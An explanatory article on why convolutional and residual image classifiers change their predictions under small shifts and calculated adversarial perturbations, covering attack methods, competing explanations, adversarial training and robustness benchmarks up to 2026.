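# How small changes to an image alter the predictions of convolutional and residual networks

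## What a stable image classifier is, and why convolution was expected to provide one

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "the digit 7". Since the early 2010s, most image classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic that use numbers, called weights, learned from labelled examples. A classifier is stable if a small change to an image does not change the predicted class. The standard for stability is human vision, since a person who recognises a dog in a photograph still recognises it when the picture shifts one pixel to the left or becomes slightly grainy.

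Convolutional networks, for years the usual choice for image classification, seemed to have this kind of stability built in. That expectation goes back to 1980 and is based on how their layers process an image.

### From pixels to a predicted class

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Networks for photographs typically take 224 by 224 pixels, so the input is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Values from here on are divided by 255, so they lie between 0 and 1.

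A neural network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, followed by a non-linear function (often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero). Computing a hundred outputs from a 224 by 224 colour image would need about 15 million weights. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, a study of handwriting recognition, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) considered the number of weights a lesser problem than the treatment of position. The layer applies different weights to a pen stroke in the upper left corner than to the same stroke lower down, so a fully connected network has to learn to detect the stroke separately in each place. The layer also ignores which pixels are neighbours, so training would work just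 as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same fixed order.

A convolutional layer instead uses a filter, a small set of weights that covers a few neighbouring pixels and stays the same at every position. The outputs of one filter, laid out by position, form a feature map. LeNet-5, the digit reader that LeCun and colleagues built, begins with six filters of 5 by 5 weights, which turn a 32 by 32 image into six feature maps of 28 by 28. This first layer has 122,304 connections but only 156 adjustable numbers, including one constant per filter.

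A single row of pixels shows how convolution responds to a shift. If the row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the filter subtracts each value from its right-hand neighbour, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the edge. Shifting the row one place to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, so the response moves one place along with the edge.

Pooling summarises neighbouring positions of a feature map by their average or maximum. Global pooling does this over the whole map, and in the example the maximum is 1 both before and after the slide. Stride is the step from one computed position to the next. A stride of two keeps every second position, which halves the height and width of the map. This subsampling saves computation and lets later layers cover more of the image at once. LeNet-5 pools and subsamples in one operation, averaging non-overlapping 2 by 2 squares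 to shrink its maps from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14.

Residual networks, or ResNets, contain blocks that compute x + φ(x), where x is the block's input and φ is a short stack of layers, usually convolutional. If φ outputs zero, the block passes its input on unchanged, so the layers in φ only need to learn a correction to the input. If φ(x) shifts along with x, so does their sum, and the argument about position still holds.

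The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function can convert these class scores into probabilities that add up to one without changing their order.

Most experiments on stability use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and greyscale. LeCun and colleagues assembled it from digits written by American census employees and high-school students. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

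### Measuring a change and its effect

A perturbation is a change made to an input image, and calling it small requires a way to measure its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image goes up or down by 4/255, a difference that is hard to see. The ℓ∞ norm of this perturbation is 4/255, or about 0.016. Its ℓ2 norm is 4/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 6.1.

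Changing only 37 values from 0 to 1 gives the same ℓ2 norm of 6.1, but the ℓ∞ norm is then 1, the maximum, and the image shows scattered bright specks. Neither norm measures shifts well. When a chequerboard of black and white pixels moves one pixel sideways, every value flips and both norms reach their maximum, although a person sees the same chequerboard. Researchers therefore measure shifts in pixels.

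Whether a perturbation changes the prediction depends partly on how close the decision was. The margin is the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. LeCun and colleagues used this gap to decide which handwritten digits their system should decline to classify. The other thing that matters is how strongly the network magnifies differences. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

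‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The double bars stand for a norm, here ℓ2. A perturbation of norm ε can then move the list of scores by at most Lε, and the gap between any two scores by at most √2 · Lε. It follows that no perturbation with a norm below margin/(√2 · L) can change the predicted class. With a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the prediction is safe up to an ℓ2 norm of about 2.1; with a constant of 100, the guarantee shrinks to 0.021. It is only a guarantee, though. The constant has to cover the worst pair of inputs anywhere, and around a given photograph the network may be far steadier than the formula promises.

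A function is invariant to shifts if its output stays the same when the input shifts, and equivariant if its output shifts along with the input. In the row of pixels above, the filter was equivariant and the maximum over all its outputs was invariant. A classifier's final output should be invariant, since the label "dog" doesn't depend on where the dog is in the image. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, distinguish full from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy. An example is a classifier that uses only the image's power spectrum, which records how much coarse and fine detail the image contains but not where that detail is. A partially invariant system gives the same output for a pattern and its shifted copy only if the pattern is in its training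 set or is much like one that is.

Stability can also be measured in the worst case or on average. Worst-case stability means that the prediction survives the most harmful perturbation within the allowed size. Average-case stability is how often the prediction survives a perturbation drawn at random or fixed in advance. The two can differ widely for the same model. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports both for a small vision transformer, a type of network that relies more on a mechanism called attention than on convolution. The model classified 70.4% of ImageNet test images correctly. When images were shifted at random by whole pixels, with pixels that left one edge re-entering at the opposite edge, 83.7% of its predictions stayed the same. Under the worst shift for each image, accuracy fell to 50.9%, so at least a quarter of the images the model had classified correctly were misclassified under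 some shift.

Of those last two percentages, 83.7% is the share of predictions that stayed the same and 50.9% is the share that were correct. A useless program that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly stable, with a Lipschitz constant of zero, while an accurate classifier can have thin margins nearly everywhere. When two classes have almost equal scores, a tiny change in those scores can flip the prediction, so Azulay and Weiss record the average change in the top class's probability as well as the share of predictions that flip.

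### The expectation of built-in stability

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) claimed that a layered network could ignore position altogether. Kunihiko Fukushima's earlier network, the cognitron, had treated the same pattern in two places as two different patterns. For the neocognitron, he borrowed a scheme from the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had described "simple" and "complex" cells in the cat's visual system.

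The neocognitron alternates two kinds of artificial cell. An S-cell responds to one local feature, such as the peak at the top of a letter A. All the S-cells in a plane have the same weights and differ only in which part of the input they receive. A plane is what was later called a feature map. A C-cell takes its input from a patch of these S-cells and responds strongly whenever at least one of them does. If the feature moves a little, a neighbouring S-cell responds instead, and the C-cell still responds strongly. One stage tolerates only a small shift, so Fukushima stacked three. The tolerance grows from stage to stage, and each C-cell in the final layer receives information from the whole input.

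Fukushima wrote that the final response "is not affected by the pattern's position at all", nor by a small change in shape or size. His evidence was a computer simulation with an input of 16 by 16 cells. He presented the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, in random positions and without labels, until each digit activated its own C-cell in the final layer. The network then recognised shifted, distorted and noisy versions, and in a second experiment it learned to tell apart the similar letters X, Y, T and Z. With all ten digits, the network worked only if he adjusted the parameters carefully, and slight deviations had a critical effect. He blamed the small number of cell planes, which his computer's memory did not allow him to increase. These results are thin support for a claim about vision in general, and the inputs were much simpler than photographs. One parameter sets how selective the S-cells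 are, and Fukushima advised a compromise between telling similar patterns apart and tolerating distortion.

LeCun and colleagues kept the alternating design and trained all of its weights from labelled examples. They wrote that shift invariance is "automatically obtained" in a convolutional network because the same weights recur across the image, though elsewhere in the paper they claimed only "some degree" of invariance to shift, scale and distortion. They attributed this invariance partly to subsampling. Once a network has found a feature, they argued, the feature's exact position matters little and may even mislead, so a coarser map should make the output less sensitive to such changes. Their network LeNet-5 misclassified 0.95% of the MNIST test digits, against 2.95% for the best fully connected network trained on the same images. But those digits were all centred and scaled to a common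 size beforehand, so the error rate is weak evidence of how the network would handle a shift.

Pooling was expected to turn equivariance into invariance. If every layer is equivariant, summing or averaging a feature map over all positions gives the same result wherever the object lies, so a classifier that uses only these results must be invariant. Azulay and Weiss give a short proof that this holds for any pattern, familiar or not, provided that the network uses a stride of one throughout, which most networks for photographs do not.

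Training seemed to offer a second source of stability. The usual procedure takes a crop of random size and position from each training photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. The network is then as likely to receive a given view as the same view shifted by one pixel, always with the same label, so one would expect it to learn to ignore the shift. This argument applies only to the training images, and whether the invariance extends to other images has to be tested.

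Biscione and Bowers (2020), in *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs*, attribute the belief that convolution provides translation invariance to a confusion between invariance and equivariance. They quote the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2018 that convolution makes networks "innately capture" invariance to translation. To test this, they trained VGG16, a widely used convolutional network, on small items such as digits, always placed at the left edge of a black canvas, and then moved the items elsewhere. When trained from random weights, the network was accurate only at the trained position. That fits the definitions above, because VGG16 ends in fully connected layers, which weight each position separately. A copy pretrained on ImageNet recognised the items almost everywhere on the canvas. Pretraining on simpler images scattered over the canvas often had the same effect,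 although further training on harder images sometimes undid it. A convolutional network can therefore learn considerable invariance from its training data, at least as measured by average accuracy across positions, but a tiny shift may still change its prediction for individual images.

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) still lists translation invariance as a core theoretical advantage "often attributed" to convolutional networks, while explaining that a one-pixel shift can change their prediction. Researchers began to measure this failure systematically in 2017. In 2013, others had already found that they could calculate perturbations that were too faint to see but changed a trained network's prediction.

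## Calculated perturbations too faint to see, 2013 to 2016

Training a network involves repeatedly computing the gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The same calculation can be applied to the pixels, with the weights fixed, to find the change to each pixel that would most push the network towards a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used gradients this way in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the resulting images adversarial examples.

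### The first searches

For an image x and a chosen wrong class l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the network assign x + r to class l, while every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they minimised

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is low when the network is confident in class l, and c sets how heavily the size of r counts. They ran a standard optimisation routine, L-BFGS, with different values of c until the network answered l. The routine can settle on a perturbation that is larger than necessary, so the sizes they reported are upper limits on the smallest perturbation that works.

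"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) tested three kinds of network on MNIST: linear classifiers, fully connected networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder, which is a network that learns to reproduce its input. For photographs, it used AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and QuocNet, a network of about a billion weights trained on some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images, with a car detector attached. The search for faint perturbations that changed the prediction succeeded on every image tried, in every network.

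"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured distortion as the ℓ2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of values, which gives a typical change per value. Its two-layer networks classified all their MNIST training images correctly, but an average distortion of about 0.06 reduced that accuracy to zero. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 photographs was 0.0065, less than two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The altered photographs printed in the paper look unchanged, yet AlexNet classified them all as ostriches. Random noise did far less damage: with a standard deviation of 1, it made digits barely readable, but about half were still classified correctly. A network's prediction for an image can thus withstand most random changes yet fail under a much smaller calculated one.

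To test whether these perturbations exploit an accident of one training run, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained a separate network of the same design on each. The smallest perturbations that fooled the first network, with an average distortion of 0.062, transferred only weakly to the second, giving it an error rate of 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about that size. Scaled up to 0.1, they gave it an error rate of 43%, against 2.7% for noise. A third network, with a different number of units but trained on the same half as the first, misclassified 98% of the images with these larger perturbations. These measurements covered only fully connected networks on MNIST.

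Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They computed upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a difference between inputs, but noted that a large limit does not prove that harmful perturbations exist. They suggested that adversarial examples form "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits but that lie close to nearly every image, as rational numbers lie close to every real number.

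### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause, that networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x. A perturbation η changes this score by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε, which raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

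Take a 224 by 224 colour image with its 150,528 values, and suppose every weight has a size of 0.01. With ε = 4/255, the score rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 23.6.

If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.06.

Both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ norm and the same ℓ2 norm, but the first moves the score 388 times as far. That factor is the square root of the number of values in the image, so it grows with image size. A shift of 23.6 is also large in absolute terms. If two class scores differ by that much, the softmax function gives the higher-scoring class odds of more than ten billion to one over the other.

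Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers favour nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. A ReLU, for example, is linear on either side of zero. Mathematicians later proved that even random networks are nearly linear close to a typical input. If a trained network is also close to linear around an image, one gradient should be enough to find a harmful perturbation, with no need for a long search. This is the fast gradient sign method:

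η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the training error for the correct label and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction increases the error.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method caused a softmax classifier with no hidden layers to misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A deep maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network reached an error rate of 87.15% with ε = 0.1, applied to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The MNIST perturbations are plainly visible because each pixel moves by a quarter of the full range, but people can still read the digits. The only evidence for an invisible change is one demonstration with ε = 0.007 on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet.

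The pocket hypothesis and the linear account differ on what happens when a perturbation grows. Pockets should be small, so slightly more or less of the same perturbation ought to restore the correct class. Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε for one digit and plotted the ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong class kept the highest score over a wide range, as the linear account predicts. They also tested a radial basis function network, which is far from linear and responds strongly only near stored patterns. It still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. However, it generalised poorly, and the deeper versions they tried were hard to train.

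Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If different networks learn roughly the same linear function from similar data, a perturbation direction that causes errors in one should cause errors in the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a shallow softmax classifier on examples calculated for a deep maxout network. When both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network and the maxout network, the corresponding figure was 54.3%. These results fit the linear explanation, but it did not account for all the shared mistakes.

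### The distance to the nearest boundary

The fast gradient sign method needs a value of ε in advance and does not find the smallest perturbation that would change the prediction. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) estimates that minimum from the boundaries between classes. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is where two classes tie for the highest score. The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction moves the image straight to the nearest point on the boundary.

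For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is flat and the distance has an exact formula. If f(x) = w·x + b and the sign of f decides the class, the distance in ℓ2 norm is

|f(x)| / ‖w‖

and the shortest path runs parallel to w. With the weights of the earlier example, ‖w‖ is 0.01 × 388, or 3.88. An image with a score of 5 therefore lies 5/3.88 ≈ 1.3 from the boundary. Spread over 150,528 values, that is a change of about 0.003 each, less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. A random direction would typically have to go about 388 times as far, which is more than the distance between an entirely black image and an entirely white one.

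With several classes, DeepFool computes this distance for every class other than the predicted one and picks the nearest. The distance is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. In a deep network the boundaries are curved, so the algorithm replaces each score with its linear approximation at the current image, moves the image to the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries, and repeats these steps until the class changes. Enlarging the final perturbation by 2% then moves the image across the boundary. The algorithm usually needed fewer than three rounds, which suggests that the boundaries are fairly flat over such short distances.

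DeepFool's average perturbation, as a share of the image's ℓ2 norm, was 20% for a small convolutional network on MNIST and 11% for a fully connected one. It was 2.3% and 3.0% for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it was 0.27% for CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the perturbations were slightly smaller than those from the L-BFGS search, and DeepFool took 0.05 to 1.1 seconds per image, compared with over 2 to over 50 seconds for L-BFGS. DeepFool chooses the best available step at each point and may miss a smaller perturbation, so its figures are also upper limits on the minimum needed to change a prediction.

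The fast gradient sign method needed perturbations 13 times as large as DeepFool's on CaffeNet and about 25 times as large on GoogLeNet. If a network is nearly linear, one gradient step should be nearly optimal, so a large gap between the methods would be evidence against linearity. These ratios exaggerate the gap because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both methods in the ℓ2 norm, although the sign method aims for a small ℓ∞ norm, and used one ε for all images, large enough to cause errors on 90% of them. When they compared ℓ∞ norms on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the gap shrank to a factor of two or three, some of which still comes from the single ε. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, nevertheless regard the greater success of multi-step attacks as a sign that curvature matters.

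### One perturbation for most photographs

All of these methods calculate a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) asked whether a single perturbation could change the predictions for most photographs. Their algorithm starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through a set of 10,000 training photographs. Whenever a photograph keeps its predicted class despite the current perturbation, DeepFool finds the smallest addition that changes the class. The algorithm adds this to the perturbation and brings the result back within the permitted norm. It repeats the passes through the set until the perturbation changes enough predictions.

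A single such pattern, with an ℓ∞ norm of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, changed the predictions of six convolutional networks on 78% to 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, none of which had been used to calculate it. The figure for ResNet-152, a residual network with 152 layers, was 84.0%, so residual blocks gave no protection. These rates include changes from one wrong class to another, so they overstate the number of new errors. A pattern calculated from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions.

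The patterns also carried over to other networks. One calculated for the convolutional network VGG-19 changed 58.0% of ResNet-152's predictions and at least 53% of those of every other network tested. The pattern for ResNet-152 changed 45% to 51% of the other networks' predictions. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) notes that universal perturbations have generally transferred better than those calculated for single images. Later methods needed less data. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes one that computes universal perturbations from only a few images and another that uses none.

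To find out why one pattern works on so many photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined the directions of the shortest perturbations for many of them. Each of these is perpendicular to the boundary near its photograph, so it shows which way the boundary faces there. In CaffeNet, most of the directions lay close to a space of far fewer dimensions than the image has. If they had been unrelated, a universal perturbation would have done little better than random noise. The researchers then drew a random perturbation from the 100 most important dimensions, with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 4% of an average photograph's norm. It changed 38% of the predictions on new photographs. A random perturbation of the same size drawn from all dimensions changed 10%, and the universal perturbation changed 85%.

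This supports the claim of Goodfellow and colleagues that direction matters more than the exact starting image. It also shows a limit of the comparison with a linear classifier. A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary, so every shortest perturbation is parallel to the same line. CaffeNet's boundaries share many directions, but a hundred of those directions account for only part of the universal perturbation's effect. The universal perturbation is also not unique. Reordering the training photographs produced patterns for GoogLeNet that looked alike but were almost perpendicular to one another.

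### Why linearity may not be enough

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples, although linear classifiers can have them. They noted that a signed perturbation shifts the classifier's score more as the number of pixels grows, but that the score itself can grow too. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Misclassifying 99% of the digits took a perturbation of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the enlarged images had about 50 times as many pixels.

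The experiment only partly answers the linearity argument. It refutes the idea that more pixels always mean more vulnerability, but leaves open the case in which the pixels' contributions to the score largely cancel. Suppose all 150,528 weights are +0.01 and the image is a uniform grey of 0.5. The score is then about 753, and the shift of 23.6 changes it by only 3%. If a random half of the weights are -0.01 instead, the contributions mostly cancel and the score is typically about 2, so the same shift is much larger than the score. Enlarging a digit does not test this second case, because it adds pixels but no new detail and the weights stay aligned with the strokes.

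Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. The smallest change that brings an image to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, and a larger change in the same direction turns it into a member of the other class.

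They proposed that the cause is a tilted boundary lying close to the data, rather than linearity. Real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, and training does little to determine where the boundary runs outside that part. Suppose two classes have their centres at −1 and +1 along one direction, and no image varies along a second direction. A boundary perpendicular to the first direction, midway between the centres, is at a distance of 1 from each. If it leans by 89 degrees towards the second direction, it still separates the classes perfectly, but the distance drops to cos 89°, or about 0.017. A small perturbation along the second direction can then change the predicted class.

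The same happens if the images vary slightly in the second direction. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the main direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees reclassifies only 0.2% of the images, so accuracy on test images would barely change, but the distance to the boundary from a point on the main axis falls to about a sixth of its original value.

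They attributed strong tilting to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidents of its training set. When they replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem with pure noise, a classifier without regularisation, a constraint that discourages overfitting, separated even these images perfectly. Its boundary tilted 97% of a right angle from upright, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations could push an image across it. With regularisation, the tilt was 3% of a right angle, and a perturbation again had to change the right half of the image visibly. On MNIST, weaker regularisation also produced a stronger tilt, and the error rate on test images was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation.

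Regularisation did not always solve the problem. A common preprocessing step stretches all directions of variation in the data to the same scale, including those in which images hardly differ. After this step, a regularised classifier with a test error of only 1.5% had adversarial examples at a distance of around 10⁻¹⁸. These experiments all used linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin hypothesised that deep networks have a curved version of the same tilt, but they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively.

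The linearity and tilting explanations lead to different predictions. If linearity is the cause, a single step along the gradient should usually fool the network, similar networks should share their weak directions, and a remedy would require models that are less linear. If tilting is the cause, vulnerability should vary with the data and the regularisation, the weak directions should be those in which real images hardly differ, and a suitable constraint could stop the faintest perturbations from working without reducing accuracy. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that training on adversarial examples works by removing the tilt.

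Transfer is harder to explain by the overfitting part of the tilting account. Networks trained on separate halves of MNIST should overfit to different chance patterns, yet they shared many errors once the perturbations were enlarged. Both halves contain the same kinds of digits and so probably have similar directions of low variance, which might tilt both networks' decision boundaries the same way, but Tanay and Griffin did not test this. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and Salvatore and colleagues (2026) say that researchers still have no consensus on the cause.

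## Training on perturbed images, and how much stability it has bought, 2016 to 2026

One way to make a network's predictions more stable under small perturbations is to include perturbed images in its training. In 2016, researchers at Google did this with random noise, which can improve average-case stability. In 2017, a group at MIT used perturbations calculated to increase the network's error as much as possible, in order to improve worst-case stability.

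### Random noise and stability training

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, started from changes that nobody intends. JPEG compression, resizing and cropping leave slight differences between copies of the same picture, and these differences could substantially alter the output of Inception, a convolutional network. Their method, stability training, makes a copy x′ of each training image x by adding independent random noise to every pixel. Both versions go through the network f, and training minimises

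L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′))

where L₀ is the ordinary training error on the original image, D measures how far the two outputs differ, and α sets how heavily that difference counts. For classification, D is the cross-entropy between the two lists of class probabilities. Suppose the network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the original image. The penalty is 0.33 if the noisy copy gets the same probabilities, 0.69 if it gets 0.5 for each class, and 2.08 if it gets 0.1 and 0.9.

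Ordinary data augmentation also trains the network to classify the noisy copies correctly. Zheng and colleagues found that this made it worse at its original task. On a test of ranking similar images, augmentation with noise of standard deviation 0.1 lowered the score from 7,312 to 6,300, and doubling the noise lowered it to 5,065. Stability training requires only consistent outputs on the copies. This made the network better at recognising near-duplicate pictures after compression, resizing or cropping, although noise was the only distortion used in training. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compared the two methods on ImageNet. Stability training matched or beat augmentation on specific transformations and did consistently better on a wider range of distortions absent from training.

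Randomly perturbed copies of an image rarely include the most harmful perturbation, so a network trained on them can become very stable under random noise and still fail under a perturbation of the same size calculated to mislead it.

### Training on the most harmful perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of training as one optimisation problem inside another:

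min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L is the training error for an image x with label y, and E is the average over images. S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance those with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 8/255. In adversarial training, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ that most increases the current network's error, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error.

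The fast gradient sign method solves the inner problem roughly, in one step. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes several:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + s · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The search starts at a random point within the allowed set. Each step moves every pixel value by s in the direction that increases the error, and the projection Π returns any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge. If a value was 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the limit is 8, it has to stay between 92 and 108. A step of 2 from 107 gives 109, which the projection returns to 108. After the last step, the network trains on the perturbed image with its original label, which changes the weights slightly. The search then starts again, because a perturbation that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights. With ten steps per image, training needs about eleven times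 as many gradient calculations as usual.

The method depends on how close its search comes to the largest error an allowed perturbation can cause. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final errors clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the perturbations lay far apart and in nearly perpendicular directions. If the error were a linear function of the pixels throughout the allowed set, every run would have ended at the same corner, so the scattered endpoints are evidence against a strictly linear explanation of adversarial examples. The similar errors suggest that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much more harmful perturbations might exist. The search is approximate, so it can miss such perturbations and does not give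 the guarantee that an exact solution would.

Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of the test images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried. It classified 64% correctly under weaker attacks, which used perturbations calculated elsewhere without access to the network. They also found that robust classification needed much larger networks than ordinary classification.

### Why early defences looked stronger than they were

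Researchers measure a network's robust accuracy by attacking it, so a weak attack makes the estimate too high. Suppose a defence rounds pixel values before classifying an image. A tiny change in the input does not alter the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow, although harmful perturbations may still exist. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. An attack designed for a particular defence in this way is called adaptive.

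Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019 because researchers so often measured robustness badly, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). They recommended adaptive attacks, a varied set of attacks, and a check that each search has converged. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein automated part of this with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent. One increases the usual training error, and the other uses the differences between class scores to target chosen wrong classes. The third, FAB, looks for a nearby decision boundary, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model still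 classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models, and *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that they documented overestimates of more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce and others started in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It excludes networks that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, in order to keep out defences that merely obstruct gradients. In *RobustBench*, the paper describing the ranking, its creators also invited adaptive attacks so that researchers would not design new defences merely to survive AutoAttack.

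On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two defences did almost no better under attack than an undefended residual network, whose accuracy fell from 94.78% to zero. One, presented at a major conference in 2019, separated the classes in the network's hidden layers. Its accuracy fell from 89.16% on unaltered images to 0.28% under attack. The other, from 2020, trained the network so that its gradients with respect to the pixels resembled natural images, and its accuracy fell from 93.79% to 0.26%.

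AutoAttack can also overestimate a defence's accuracy under attack. A defence that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but longer attacks reduced this to 7.40%. MeanSparse (2024) suppresses small variations in the internal values of an adversarially trained network. It appeared to raise the best CIFAR-10 result from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the original network. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool, but AutoAttack's results for unusual defences need to be checked with adaptive attacks.

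### Robust accuracy by 2026

RobustBench lists the 2017 adversarial training method at 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best figure in its ranking was 65.87% in late 2020 and 73.71% in April 2026, when the CIFAR-10 table had no entries newer than 2024. The leading networks are WideResNets, residual networks with more feature maps per layer.

Much of the later gain came from additional training images. The current leader used 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 real training images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied the share of generated images used to train a vision transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack was 56.9% with only real images and 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated. The effect may be smaller for convolutional networks, because transformers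 generally need more data.

For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled RobustBench's results in July 2026, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) checked several networks on the same 1,000 validation images. The table below also includes CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Perturbation sizes are ℓ∞ norms, and robust accuracy in the RobustBench rows is the lowest known figure.

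| Images and perturbation size | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench, April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues, 2025 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench, April 2026 |
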